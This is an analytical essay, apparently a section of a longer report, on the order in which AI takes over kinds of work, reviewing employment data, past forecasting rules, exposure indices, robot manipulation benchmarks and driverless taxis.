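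### Fewer jobs for beginners

Employment data suggest that AI has affected young workers first. In an August 2026 update to Stanford's "Canaries" study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers in general. The 19% is a relative gap, not the share of these young workers who lost their jobs. The same gap would appear if their employment stayed the same while their peers' grew by 23%.

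An earlier study, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, 2025), used US résumés and job postings to compare firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that hadn't. Junior employment fell at the adopters relative to the other firms, while senior employment did not. The adopters had mostly slowed junior hiring rather than dismissing juniors. Comparing firms addresses the question more directly than comparing occupations, but firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already have had other plans for their workforce.

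Anthropic's workforce appears to show an even larger change. According to the headline of Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the company's junior technical hiring fell from 27% to 9%. If these are shares of all technical hires, the number of juniors hired may not have fallen, since a company that hired 27 juniors among 100 people one year and 27 among 300 the next would show the same drop. An AI developer is also a very unusual employer.

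Other causes could produce a similar gap. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also easy to do from home, and beginners may be harder to train and supervise remotely. A firm that switched to remote work might therefore hire fewer beginners with or without AI. A general slowdown in hiring also hurts recent graduates most, because they have no job to keep. Comparing remote jobs with on-site jobs that are equally exposed to AI would help separate these explanations.

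Even if AI caused the whole gap, that wouldn't show that junior work is the easiest for AI. Employers call work junior when it requires little experience, when mistakes do little harm, or when it teaches beginners something they will need later. Some junior work is hard for AI, such as setting up equipment or dealing with an upset customer in person, and some senior work is easy for it, such as summarising a long report or drafting a routine letter. Success rates in the MIT study of office work varied by kind of task, but the study didn't rank tasks by seniority.

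Firms can also cut junior jobs without automating all the tasks in them. If AI does half of a junior's work, senior colleagues can take back the rest, as in the example of the expert and the routine task. Not hiring someone is usually easier than dismissing an experienced employee, so a firm that needs less labour will tend to cut recruitment first, whichever tasks AI has taken over.

Business Today reports that Anthropic's software engineers handed most routine development to AI, while managers doubled the number of changes they made to the company's code. Setting up, directing and supervising AI accounted for 22% of interactive AI sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% in autumn 2025. AI agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to give instructions, make a decision or approve something.

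## How earlier predictions of the order fared

Economists and AI researchers have tried for decades to predict which work machines would take over next, and some of their rules are now old enough to check. A prediction can be wrong about the order, the dates, or both. Suppose someone expects three achievements in 2020, 2030 and 2040, and they arrive in 2018, 2021 and 2024. The last date is off by 16 years, but the concordance is 1 because the order is correct. If the predicted dates were instead 2020, 2021 and 2022, and the achievements arrived in 2022, 2021 and 2020, no date would be off by more than two years, but the concordance would be 0 because the order is reversed.

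### Work that follows explicit rules

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task routine "if it can be accomplished by machines following explicit programmed rules". They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks, such as record-keeping, calculation and repetitive assembly, and to make people more productive in nonroutine mental work, such as medical diagnosis, legal writing and managing others. They expected little effect on nonroutine manual work, such as truck driving and cleaning.

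This order has little to do with how hard people find a task. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque both counted as nonroutine, although the paper calls them "minor undertakings for most adults". People can do these tasks but can't state the procedure, so nobody could write it into a program.

The rule fitted the late twentieth century fairly well. Autor and colleagues measured how much American jobs involved each kind of task, on a scale where the 1960 average was 50. By 1998 the average had risen to 62 for nonroutine work with other people and 59 for nonroutine analysis, and had fallen to 44 for routine mental work. The shifts were largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest. Routine manual work ended at 49, almost where it started. Nonroutine manual work fell to 41, but that decline had begun in the 1960s, before most industries had computers.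 All these data predate the paper, so the fit doesn't show that the rule could predict the future.

The rule did worse after 2003, because its premise was that machines need explicit instructions. Language models can draft legal documents even though nobody has written down the rules for doing so. Autor and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that nonroutine mental tasks did "not (yet)" lend themselves to computers and noting that neural networks were under development. A bigger limitation for forecasting is that the rule doesn't rank nonroutine tasks, so we can't use it to predict whether legal writing or truck driving comes first.

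### Three bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, tried to supply that order. They expected computers to do well "when a problem can be specified", meaning that success can be measured and easily checked. Much of that specification could come from data. For example, Google measured and improved its translation software using United Nations documents that experts had translated into six languages. With enough data, they argued, it was already technically possible to automate almost any task outside three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

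With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They then trained a program to predict these labels from nine O*NET ratings, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations. Occupations with 47% of US employment had a probability of automation above 70%, over "perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, which gives an order:

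| Stage | Work expected to be automated | What holds up the later stages |
|---|---|---|
| First wave | Transport, office support, production, many sales and service jobs | |
| Slow period | Installation, maintenance and repair | Perception and manipulation |
| Second wave | Management, education, health care, the arts, science and engineering | Creative and social intelligence |

When the researchers trained the program on half the labels, it reproduced the other half well, scoring 0.89 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. This shows that they had labelled occupations consistently, but their labels could still have been wrong about the future.

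Judged by what AI can do, much of the forecast's order between physical and mental work looks reversed. Frey and Osborne expected automation to reach dishwashers before public relations specialists, and placed mathematicians in the second wave because developing new mathematics takes creativity. At the start of 2026, home robots still couldn't fold laundry, but by September AI had solved every problem in FrontierMath's research-level tier. In METR's comparison of domains, AI had also improved much more slowly at driving than at software or mathematics.

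Frey and Osborne meant their prediction to apply to whole occupations, and by that measure the result is still open. Neither dishwashers nor mathematicians have disappeared, and the two decades from 2013 don't end until 2033. Frey and Osborne also did not try to estimate how many jobs firms would automate, since that depends on wages, regulation and public acceptance.

Frey and Osborne's reasoning about creativity has held up less well than their general rule. They thought the main obstacle was that nobody could state creative values clearly enough to put them in a program. Language models avoided this obstacle by learning from examples. Frey and Osborne had described that method for other nonroutine tasks, and had foreseen that programs might learn to write software from large databases of code. But they still scored most science and engineering jobs as low-risk, because they treated originality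 as a barrier to automation.

### A second of thought, and cheap prediction

In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, Ng (2016) wrote that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person "less than one second of thought". His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on security video and deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian.

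Ng's reason was that almost all recent progress had come from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to turn an input into a simple output. A program that tags people in photographs needed tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures. Tasks that take only a quick judgement suit this method, probably because people can label many examples cheaply.

Only quick mental tasks that AI still can't do would be counterexamples to the rule. AI's success at jobs that take people hours is consistent with it, because the rule doesn't imply that AI will fail at longer tasks. One possible counterexample is handling moving pop-up windows, which desktop agents failed to do in *OSWorld 2.0*, though part of that problem was how the agents saw the screen.

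The rule had a counterexample from the start if it is read as a prediction that AI would do quick tasks before slow ones. Earlier in 2016, AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, at a game in which people can think about a single move for minutes. In software, where METR has measured task lengths, quick tasks did mostly come first. In a talk, *AI is the new electricity*, Ng called the rule "highly imperfect" and added that AI could do much of a security guard's job because it strings together many one-second judgements. If a long job counts as a series of one-second tasks, the rule excludes far less work than it seems to.

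In their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb proposed a broader rule, which Erdil quotes: "What will new AI technologies make so cheap? Prediction." In *Cheap Prediction*, an extract from the book, they argue that many everyday decisions contain hidden predictions, so better predictions would improve decisions throughout business and private life. This implies that AI would spread first through work that depends on recognising or forecasting something, and that people would still judge what to do about it.

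The three economists defended this view after chatbots arrived, in *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* (Harvard Business Review, 2024), which argues that programs that write and draw are still prediction engines and that people must supply suitable data and judgement. This is a fair description of pretraining, but a less complete one of reinforcement learning, which rewards the result of a whole attempt.

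Even if it is right to describe essays, software and proofs as prediction, doing so makes the rule less useful as a forecast, because the rule then doesn't separate the tasks AI will do soon from those it will do much later. Someone who accepted the rule in 2018 could not have worked out from it that AI would write essays before it could tidy a house.

### Asking researchers for dates

The 2016 survey by Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues is easier to check because it asked machine-learning researchers for dates. Each participant answered a random subset of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Some questions were about particular tasks, such as translating languages and folding laundry, while others asked when machines would outperform people at everything.

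In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Levermore (2023) evaluated the predictions about particular tasks using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Version of the experts' forecasts | Brier score |
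|---|---|
| As given | 0.21 |
| Every achievement expected later, by a factor of 1.5 | 0.26 |
| Every achievement expected sooner, by a factor of 1.5 | 0.29 |

The experts therefore had no large overall tendency to predict achievements too early or too late. Levermore concludes that they did fairly well, but their score of 0.21 is only slightly better than they would have got by answering 50% every time. He also warns that some of his judgements about which achievements had happened were subjective, and that accuracy on these tasks may reveal little about accuracy on longer-term questions.

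A Brier score measures how close each forecast was to its own outcome, not whether the forecasts put the tasks in the right order. A score of 0.21 is therefore compatible with many different concordances. The experts could have made similar errors across the whole list, or they could have been too optimistic about robots and too pessimistic about language. Those two patterns would have very different implications for the bottom-up claim.

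A commenter on Levermore's post was much less impressed by the next survey, from 2022. According to the comment, researchers still expected several achievements to take about five years, including some that ChatGPT managed a few months later. If so, their dates for those tasks were much too late. They may still have had the order right, because the tasks they expected to take even longer may also have arrived later.

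*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers newly contacted for the second survey, in 2019, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, which was not significantly different from the result of the first survey in 2016. The survey team also questioned some of the 2016 participants again and could match 49 people's answers. Agreement between the surveys shows that opinion was stable, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate.

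### Why exposure indices disagree

Exposure indices turn rules like these into a score for every occupation. Schaal compares his own index with several others, each of which rests on a different idea of what makes a job exposed:

| Index | What gives an occupation a high score |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Little need for dexterity, originality or social skill |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2018 | Tasks suited to machine learning |
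| Webb, 2019 | Patents whose text resembles descriptions of the job's tasks |
| Felten and colleagues, 2021 | A close connection to AI benchmarks |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2024 | Tasks that people could do in half the time with GPT-4 |

Schaal reports a correlation of only 0.31 between Webb's and Felten's indices. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, the indices would agree on which of two randomly chosen occupations is more exposed about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.31 does not mean that the indices disagree by over 70%, although Schaal describes them that way.

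Schaal's index has a correlation of 0.72 with Eloundou's, or a concordance of about 0.76 on the same assumption. Part of this agreement may arise because language models rated O*NET tasks for both.

Indices from before and after the arrival of language models differ most on writing, persuasion and physical work. Public relations specialists score low on Frey and Osborne's index because the job takes originality and social skill. They score high on Eloundou's index, which counts the tasks that GPT-4 can speed up, because much of their work is drafting text. Dishwashers score high on the older index because their job has few bottlenecks to automation, and low on the newer one because a text program can do almost nothing to speed it up.

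Not all older indices pointed towards low-skilled work. Webb's 2019 index separated AI from robots and ordinary software, and he concluded that AI, unlike the other two, mainly targeted high-skilled tasks. When the other measures are held constant, Schaal's scores rise with Webb's AI scores and fall with Webb's robot scores. Older and newer indices therefore disagree partly because their makers had different technologies in mind.

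The indices also measure different outcomes, so two that disagree could both be right. AI might halve the time a lawyer spends on many tasks without being able to do the whole job. Lawyers would then correctly score low on Frey and Osborne's index and high on Eloundou's.

Eloundou's index has the best evidence behind it, at least for the present. Schaal cites a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in which the index correlated at more than 0.7 with how people used the chatbot. But the index was designed around an existing language model, and predicting where people will use such a model is easier than predicting what a different kind of AI will do.

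### Extrapolation and first principles

Erdil argued in March 2025 that most of these failures come from picturing future AI as a better version of present AI. He thinks this kind of extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does with some competence. For tasks it can't do at all, he recommends reasoning from first principles about the brain's computing power, the supply of training data and the cost of giving a model feedback.

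METR's time horizons allow a rough check of extrapolation on tasks AI could already do. At METR's original doubling time of 207 days, the one-hour horizon of February 2025 would have grown to about 3.4 hours after one year and 12 hours after two. The trend correctly predicted growth but underestimated its speed. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours after one year, or about 7 hours if METR's public tasks are excluded.

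When ARC-AGI-3 launched, AI scores were close to zero, so there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Within six months, the best score under the Standard harness was above 60%. This supports Erdil's warning about extrapolation, but it doesn't show that reasoning from first principles would have predicted the rise or its date.

Erdil's own calculation shows how uncertain the alternative is. He treats the brain as proof that a learning algorithm of less than 100 megabytes can produce human-level ability, and estimates that evolution can't have used more than 10⁴⁵ FLOP to find it. He thinks AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP in total by 2025 and would have used about 1,000 times as much by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, the extra three powers of ten give a 3/15, or 20%, chance of finding a good enough algorithm. He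 halves this to 10% for uncertainty about the model, then argues that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

Most of the uncertainty in this calculation comes from the assumption about how the required computing power is distributed. Nobody knows whether a search by engineers resembles evolution closely enough for 10⁴⁵ FLOP to be a useful limit. The calculation also gives only a date for human-level AI. For the order of tasks, Erdil relies on the argument from evolution and training data described earlier.

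### A small growth estimate

Erdil's main recent example of naive extrapolation is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise US output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs it from four numbers. Language models could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages, and automation would be profitable for 23% of those. Firms would save 30% of labour costs on the automated tasks, and labour makes up about half of total costs.

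share of tasks automated = 20% × 23% = 4.6%

saving on those tasks = 30% × 50% = 15%

total gain = 4.6% × 15% ≈ 0.7%

Erdil gets 0.8%, because he converts a 15% fall in costs into a 17.6% rise in productivity (1/0.85). He considers the result reasonable for a technology that is just a better version of the language models of the time, but he objects that over ten years, AI should also learn to do many tasks outside the original 20%.

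The estimate is very sensitive to this. If AI could affect 50% of tasks, automation were profitable for 60% of those, and it cut total costs by 25%, the gain would be 7.5%, more than ten times the estimate. These numbers are invented, but none of them requires AI that can do everything.

The 23% figure is another weak point because it comes from a study of computer vision. A firm may have to build a vision system for a single purpose, while one language model can do many kinds of work. Automation could therefore be profitable for a larger share of language tasks than of vision tasks.

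Acemoglu has reason to be cautious, because AI that can do a task doesn't necessarily raise output. The vision study found that firms would lose money by automating most of the tasks that machines could do. Even a profitable system takes time to adopt, and firms may need to reorganise their work around it. Anyone who replaces Acemoglu's 20% with a larger number also has to explain which tasks will be added and when, which people using the earlier rules often got wrong. Acemoglu's estimate is best read as the gain from the abilities AI had when he made it. As a ten-year forecast, it assumes that the list of tasks AI can do will hardly grow, which is a strong assumption given how much the list grew in the previous ten years.

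### Do first-principles forecasts have a better record?

Erdil's examples don't settle this, because the two predictions he contrasts most directly are for dates that haven't arrived yet. In 1999, the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second and used the falling price of computing to predict human-level AI in 2029. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come in the past 20 years and extrapolated from their answers that human-level AI was a century or more away. Recent progress has made Kurzweil's date look much better, but he could still be wrong.

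The line between the two methods is also less clear than Erdil suggests. Autor and colleagues began with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards, and reasoned from there about what any machine that follows stored instructions can do. Frey and Osborne asked why creativity would be hard to program. Both groups reasoned from principles rather than extending a trend, but they mistakenly treated the need for someone to state the rules or values as a lasting barrier.

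Erdil's criticism of Frey and Osborne is partly unfair for the same reason. He quotes their sentence about programmers having to write rules for every contingency, and argues that deep learning proved it wrong. But in the same section, Frey and Osborne also argue that computers are spreading to every nonroutine task for which large amounts of data become available. They correctly saw that machines could learn without explicit rules, but misjudged which tasks data could solve.

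If these cases count as reasoning from principles, so do the many other bold predictions that researchers have based on their understanding of intelligence, including those that failed. People may remember the successes better. Frey and Osborne mention a failed prediction by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who reportedly said in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away.

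Erdil's forecast about science is a better test, because it concerns the order of tasks and contradicts another forecast. Eloundou and colleagues had concluded that tasks requiring scientific skills were likely to resist automation by language models. Erdil predicted the opposite, arguing that people have not inherited highly efficient algorithms for scientific reasoning. Progress in mathematics has since matched his prediction. But his article included a chart of how much reasoning models had already improved at mathematics, so someone could have made the same prediction by extrapolating from it. Laboratory science is a harder test for both his argument and extrapolation, since it also involves handling equipment and waiting for results.

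## What the orderings predict next

Progress in mathematics has already confirmed one of Erdil's forecasts, but predictions for most other kinds of work are still untested. The table applies four orderings to six of these kinds of work. Human difficulty means how much training people need, and length means how long a typical task takes. The third ordering depends on how many recorded examples exist and how easily the results can be marked. Evolutionary age means how far the work relies on old skills such as seeing and moving, which Erdil expects machines to master late. Visual computer work means operating programs through their screens or judging how a page looks.

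| Kind of work | Human difficulty | Length | Data and checkability | Evolutionary age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | Late | Late | Early for mathematics, late for laboratory work | Early for abstract reasoning |
| Management | Late | Late | Late | Early for remote parts |
| Text-based office work | Middle | Middle | Middle | Early |
| Visual computer work | Early | Early | Middle | Middle |
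| Driving | Early | Early | Middle | Late |
| Skilled manual work | Middle | Middle | Late | Late |

Each entry is a rough judgement about a broad field, so exceptions are easy to find. The first two columns are identical, partly because work that takes years to learn tends to involve long projects. The columns would differ for reading a chest X-ray, which takes years to learn but only minutes to do.

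Text-based office work is a poor test of the four orderings because it doesn't come late in any of them. The 88% to 97% success rate that the MIT researchers project for 2030 could be consistent with all four. Visual computer work is a better test because it is quick and easy for people, yet agents' performance on it in 2025 was about two years behind their performance on software. That gap is evidence against the orderings in the first two columns.

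Research, management and driving are the best tests, because ranking tasks by human difficulty puts them at the opposite end from ranking by evolutionary age. Management also tests evolutionary age against the availability of data. Large organisations are recent, so evolutionary age predicts early progress, but the data ordering predicts later progress because few records show which decisions were good, and the results may take years to appear.

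### Erdil's early and late lists

In December 2024, Erdil named four kinds of work that he expected AI to automate, at least partly, before the rest of the economy. The first is abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research. People haven't done research long enough for evolution to have made them good at it, and researchers speak of large gaps between typical and outstanding colleagues. He saw only one obstacle, a shortage of good training data, and thought developers could get around it by paying people to write examples and having models generate more.

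The second is software engineering, which met all his conditions because public code is plentiful, humans did not evolve to write software, and top engineers are substantially better than typical ones. The third is art that needs no bodily skill and no human artist, such as novels, recorded music and digital images.

The fourth, high-level management that people can do remotely, is the least secure. Erdil thinks people are particularly bad at running large organisations and differ enormously in how well they do it. But he expects the shortage of data to be severe, and he expects social and legal reasons to keep people in the jobs. He therefore predicts that AI will make managers much more productive rather than run companies itself. This forecast is hard to test, because a manager who uses AI to summarise reports would count in its favour even if AI made none of the decisions.

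Erdil's late group is made up of jobs that require a lot of perception and movement, such as car mechanic, plumber and surgeon. He leaves out teachers and pharmacists, though they also work in person, because he thinks their work requires neither complex perception nor dexterity.

Teaching is a doubtful exception. A primary-school teacher spends much of the day watching faces and working out who is lost or upset. Reading other people is an old skill with obvious value for survival, so by Erdil's two conditions it should be hard to automate. The forecast might hold only for the part of the job that resembles explaining fractions to a motivated adult.

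### What Schaal's average assumes

Schaal scored O\*NET tasks on what they fundamentally require, so that his index would outlast those based on current AI. Each task gets four scores from 0 to 2, for performance variation, training data, tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words) and the brain's algorithmic advantage. A higher score always means the task is easier to automate, so a task that needs years of experience gets 0 for tacit knowledge. Schaal then averaged the task scores for each occupation, counting core tasks twice.

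Debugging software might score 2, 2, 1 and 2, for an average of 1.75, while repairing household plumbing might score 1, 0, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.25. Debugging's data score and plumbing's last score come from Schaal's instructions to the models, and the other scores are illustrative.

The index ranked management high and construction low. It also put online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers near the top, and riggers, power-line installers and oil-field labourers near the bottom.

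Averaging assumes that strength on one factor makes up for weakness on another. A senior management task with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 2 would average 1.25. But if AI can't do the task without the missing experience, the zero should determine the overall score, just as one excessive demand can make a model fail a question in ADeLe. An index based on each task's lowest score could rank management much lower.

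Using language models as raters adds another problem. Pharmacy technicians ranked fifth, which Schaal suspects is an error. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the three models, gave high scores to nearly every job with "technician" in its title, including forest and library technicians. It also returned usable scores for only about 60% of tasks. The other two models agreed well (a correlation of 0.81), but they received the same instructions. Those instructions set the last factor to 0 for tasks that need significant physical handling, so construction's low ranking partly follows from the wording.

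Schaal takes the 0.72 correlation with Eloundou's index as support for having language models do the rating. The correlation suggests that rankings stay similar when the instructions change. But it makes the theory harder to test, because employment figures that fit one index will mostly fit the other too.

### Exposure at four stages

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, rated the same work at four stages of AI: machine learning before chatbots, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. They had a language model split O\*NET's tasks into 99,157 smaller ones. Three models then estimated how much time AI could save on each, whether AI could finish it alone, and whether people kept a lasting advantage. The formula for a task is:

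exposure = (time saved + share AI can finish + 100 − share where people keep an advantage) / 3

All the inputs are percentages. If AI could save 60% of a task's time and finish 40% of it alone, and people kept an advantage on 30%, the task's exposure would be 57.

Average exposure across occupations rose from 12 to 27 with chatbots, to 36 with reasoning models and to 45 with agents. Exposure also varied more between occupations, with the standard deviation growing from 7 points to 17. The table shows some of the largest and smallest rises from the first stage to the last, with wages in 2020 dollars.

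| Occupation | Rise in exposure | Hourly wage | Workers with a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 65 points | $38 | 75% |
| Medical transcriptionists | 58 points | $14 | 35% |
| Software developers | 57 points | $52 | 88% |
| Housekeeping cleaners | 11 points | $12 | 8% |
| Roofers | 10 points | $18 | 6% |
| Dishwashers | 9 points | $11 | 5% |

If schooling measures how hard a job is for people, exposure generally rose more in harder jobs. In the quarter of occupations with the largest rises, 63% of workers had a degree, compared with 11% in the quarter with the smallest. Medical transcriptionists are an exception. They earn about as much as cleaners, but their exposure rose as much as software developers' did. Transcription and software development both consist of reading and writing on a computer, which seems to matter more than how much training a job takes.

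On these ratings, the newest step, from reasoning models to agents, raised exposure by 19 points for a mixed group of office support workers and by 11 points for programmers, whose scores were already high.

The ratings are weak evidence about when robots will reach manual jobs. The models read a description of agents as unable to act in the physical world, and one of the three questions treated physical presence as a human advantage, so dishwashing was very unlikely to score well. The researchers also adjusted the ratings so that no rating fell from one stage to the next.

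In a survey separate from the ratings, the share of workers in each occupation who said they used generative AI correlated at 0.71 with the rise in exposure but had no relation to exposure at the first stage. The index therefore tracks where people use today's AI, but this doesn't show whether it will track use of the next kind.

### What robots can do in late 2026

Manufacturers have begun to build humanoid robots in quantity. In *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, Owens (2026) reported in October that Tesla had started making its Optimus robot, and that Elon Musk thought customers could receive the first ones in 2027. The head of the start-up Figure AI said the company had about 740 humanoids by the second quarter of 2026, up from just over 100 at the end of 2025 (News.ru, *В американском стартапе роботов стало больше, чем сотрудников-людей*). These figures don't measure how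 much useful work the robots do.

Robot policies, the programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements, have done less well in tests. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a test in which a real robot had to prepare a cucumber, which involves handling a tool and cutting. The best version of the researchers' system succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and an established rival in 10 of 20, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had switched off their system's self-correction to make the comparison fair, so it might do better in normal use.

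Small changes in a task can greatly affect how often a policy succeeds. *ManipScope* (2026) gave each policy 100 trials at each task. π0 grasped a mallet 94 times but never placed a box of tea on a stand, while G0.5 grasped the mallet 79 times and placed the tea box 67 times. A person would do either task in seconds without thinking, so neither human difficulty nor length explains why π0 succeeds at one and fails at the other. Policies did tend to do better on tasks that ended with a grasp than on those that also required placing the object, as one would expect if each extra step is a chance to fail.

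Policies also succeed less often in unfamiliar conditions. In the simulated tasks of *X2Real* (2026), the developers' own policy succeeded 53.9% of the time in conditions like those it was trained in and 34.3% of the time in changed conditions. On tasks that depend on contact, such as plugging in a charger or turning a screw, the policies often had success rates near zero, although they completed some of the steps.

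*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) is the most useful of these tests for comparing the orderings. It tested policies, without special training, on tasks that required reasoning about objects. No policy succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. Success fell below 20% when the object was hidden or covered, and to zero when it was inside a container. Infants learn early that hidden things still exist, so this looks like a clear case of Moravec's paradox.

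But policies of different designs failed in very similar ways. All had trained on the same collection of robot demonstrations, in which hidden objects are rare, and the researchers suspect that this scarcity caused the failures. If they are right, the data ordering explains the result better than evolution does. Their explanation is a reasonable guess, but they haven't yet confirmed it by adding more examples of hidden objects.

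General-purpose models also struggle when they control a body. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested ten of them on 182 manipulation tasks each. GPT-6 Astra, which had cleared the hardest tier of FrontierMath, completed 76, and Claude Fable completed 45, with nine missing records counted as failures. In a separate test of sitting down, Astra found its target in six episodes and, in five of those, came within 20 centimetres and gave the command to sit, but it never succeeded. Gemini 4 Argon found the target in seven of eight episodes and didn't succeed either.

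All these tasks are much simpler than rewiring a house. As of late 2026, then, skilled manual work is among the later tasks for AI, as both the evolutionary and the data orderings imply. Ordering tasks by how hard humans find them predicts this less well, because robots fail at things too easy for an electrician to count as part of the job.

### Driverless cars

Driving relies on sight, quick reactions and a sense of how other people will move, all of which evolved long ago. Erdil doesn't mention driving, but his rule about perception and movement implies that AI would master it late. Driverless taxis are past the experimental stage, which suggests that not all physical work comes last.

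Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has instead been running driverless taxis commercially for years. It opened its Phoenix service to the public in 2020. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities with the service by September 2026. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas and relays Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each. Those estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars, a third of them around San Francisco.

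Waymo's weekly paid rides grew from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 by March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. Uber provides more than a million rides an hour worldwide, so it matches that weekly total in less than half an hour. Driverless taxis are therefore well past the experimental stage but still a tiny part of the market.

California publishes better figures than Waymo does. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state that September, 50% more than a year earlier. But the cars stayed off freeways for more than two months until the end of July, and rides over the whole summer quarter were 3% below the spring. Nearly 48% of miles that quarter were driven without a passenger. Staff helped cars remotely about four times per hundred rides, or once every 200 miles, so the service still depends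 on people, though on far fewer than one per car.

The best independent evidence on safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, counting only crashes that someone would normally report to the police (Jacobs, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where its cars had driven few miles (ConsumerAffairs, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*).

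Waymo's crash rate is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Allowing for chance variation in a count of that size, the true reduction would be between roughly 60% and 76%, so luck is unlikely to explain it. The driving conditions are a bigger concern. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and the cars did not use highways. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the cars as safer "on a limited scale".

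Waymo sells complete journeys with nobody at the wheel, while Erdil expects people to keep the management jobs on his early list, so the strict claim that all physical work comes last is wrong. The weaker claim that work requiring dexterity comes late still holds. Driving mostly requires controlling steering and speed without touching anything, whereas a plumber has to grip, twist and feel when a thread has caught. A company can also record millions of miles from cars that people were going to drive anyway, but nobody collects comparable recordings of plumbers' hands.

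Driving gives mixed support to the ordering by human difficulty. Most adults learn to drive and hardly any can do research mathematics, and Waymo's public service came before AI's success at FrontierMath's hardest tier. But chess machines beat the world champion more than twenty years before that service opened. Whether driving looks early or late depends on which of these tasks it is compared with.

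### Preparing instead of predicting

In his essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan argues that people put too much weight on such forecasts because they assume the next breakthrough would change society almost at once. New technology has usually spread slowly. Electric power, for example, took 40 years to replace steam in factories. Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and there was little reason to doubt that the cars would eventually work, so governments had plenty of time to decide how to compensate drivers. In his view they wasted that time, and some are now reacting with proposed bans.

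He also warns that Moravec's paradox gives false comfort about robots, because someone who believes that manual work is safe for decades has no reason to prepare for a breakthrough. He advises putting less effort into forecasting and more into adapting to technology that already exists. This suits driving well, because a driverless service needs cars, depots and permits in each new city, and anyone can see these being put in place.

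The strongest reply is that some capabilities spread, or do harm, before institutions can adjust. Software needs no depots, and Dominski and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. In surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, 45% of workers in the average occupation said they used generative AI at work. Young workers have also declined in occupations more exposed to AI, by 3% to 5% per standard deviation of exposure in three-year periods ending in 2025 and by about 8% in those ending in 2026. The researchers don't claim that AI caused this decline.

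Narayanan could answer that workers can use AI without being displaced by it. The same study found no significant fall in total employment in the more exposed occupations, which is consistent with slow diffusion.

That answer works less well for deliberate harm. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs only one capable program, and the damage can come within days of its release, while the hospital may need years to replace old equipment. In such cases, defenders have to start preparing before the capability exists, which requires predicting roughly what is coming.

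Even when change is slow, people have to choose what to prepare for. A government that had followed Frey and Osborne's ranking in 2013 would have retrained dishwashers before public relations specialists. Narayanan's advice to adapt to technology already in use limits the damage from such mistakes, because it requires less foresight. This approach works best where deployment is slow and visible, and worst where a single user can do great harm.

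### Results that would separate the orderings

Robots offer the most direct test of the data explanation against the evolutionary one. Researchers could add many examples of hidden and contained objects to the training of the *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* policies and change nothing else. A large improvement on new objects would suggest that the robots had mainly lacked data. If they still failed after practising as much as a child does, Erdil's evolutionary explanation would gain a lot of support.

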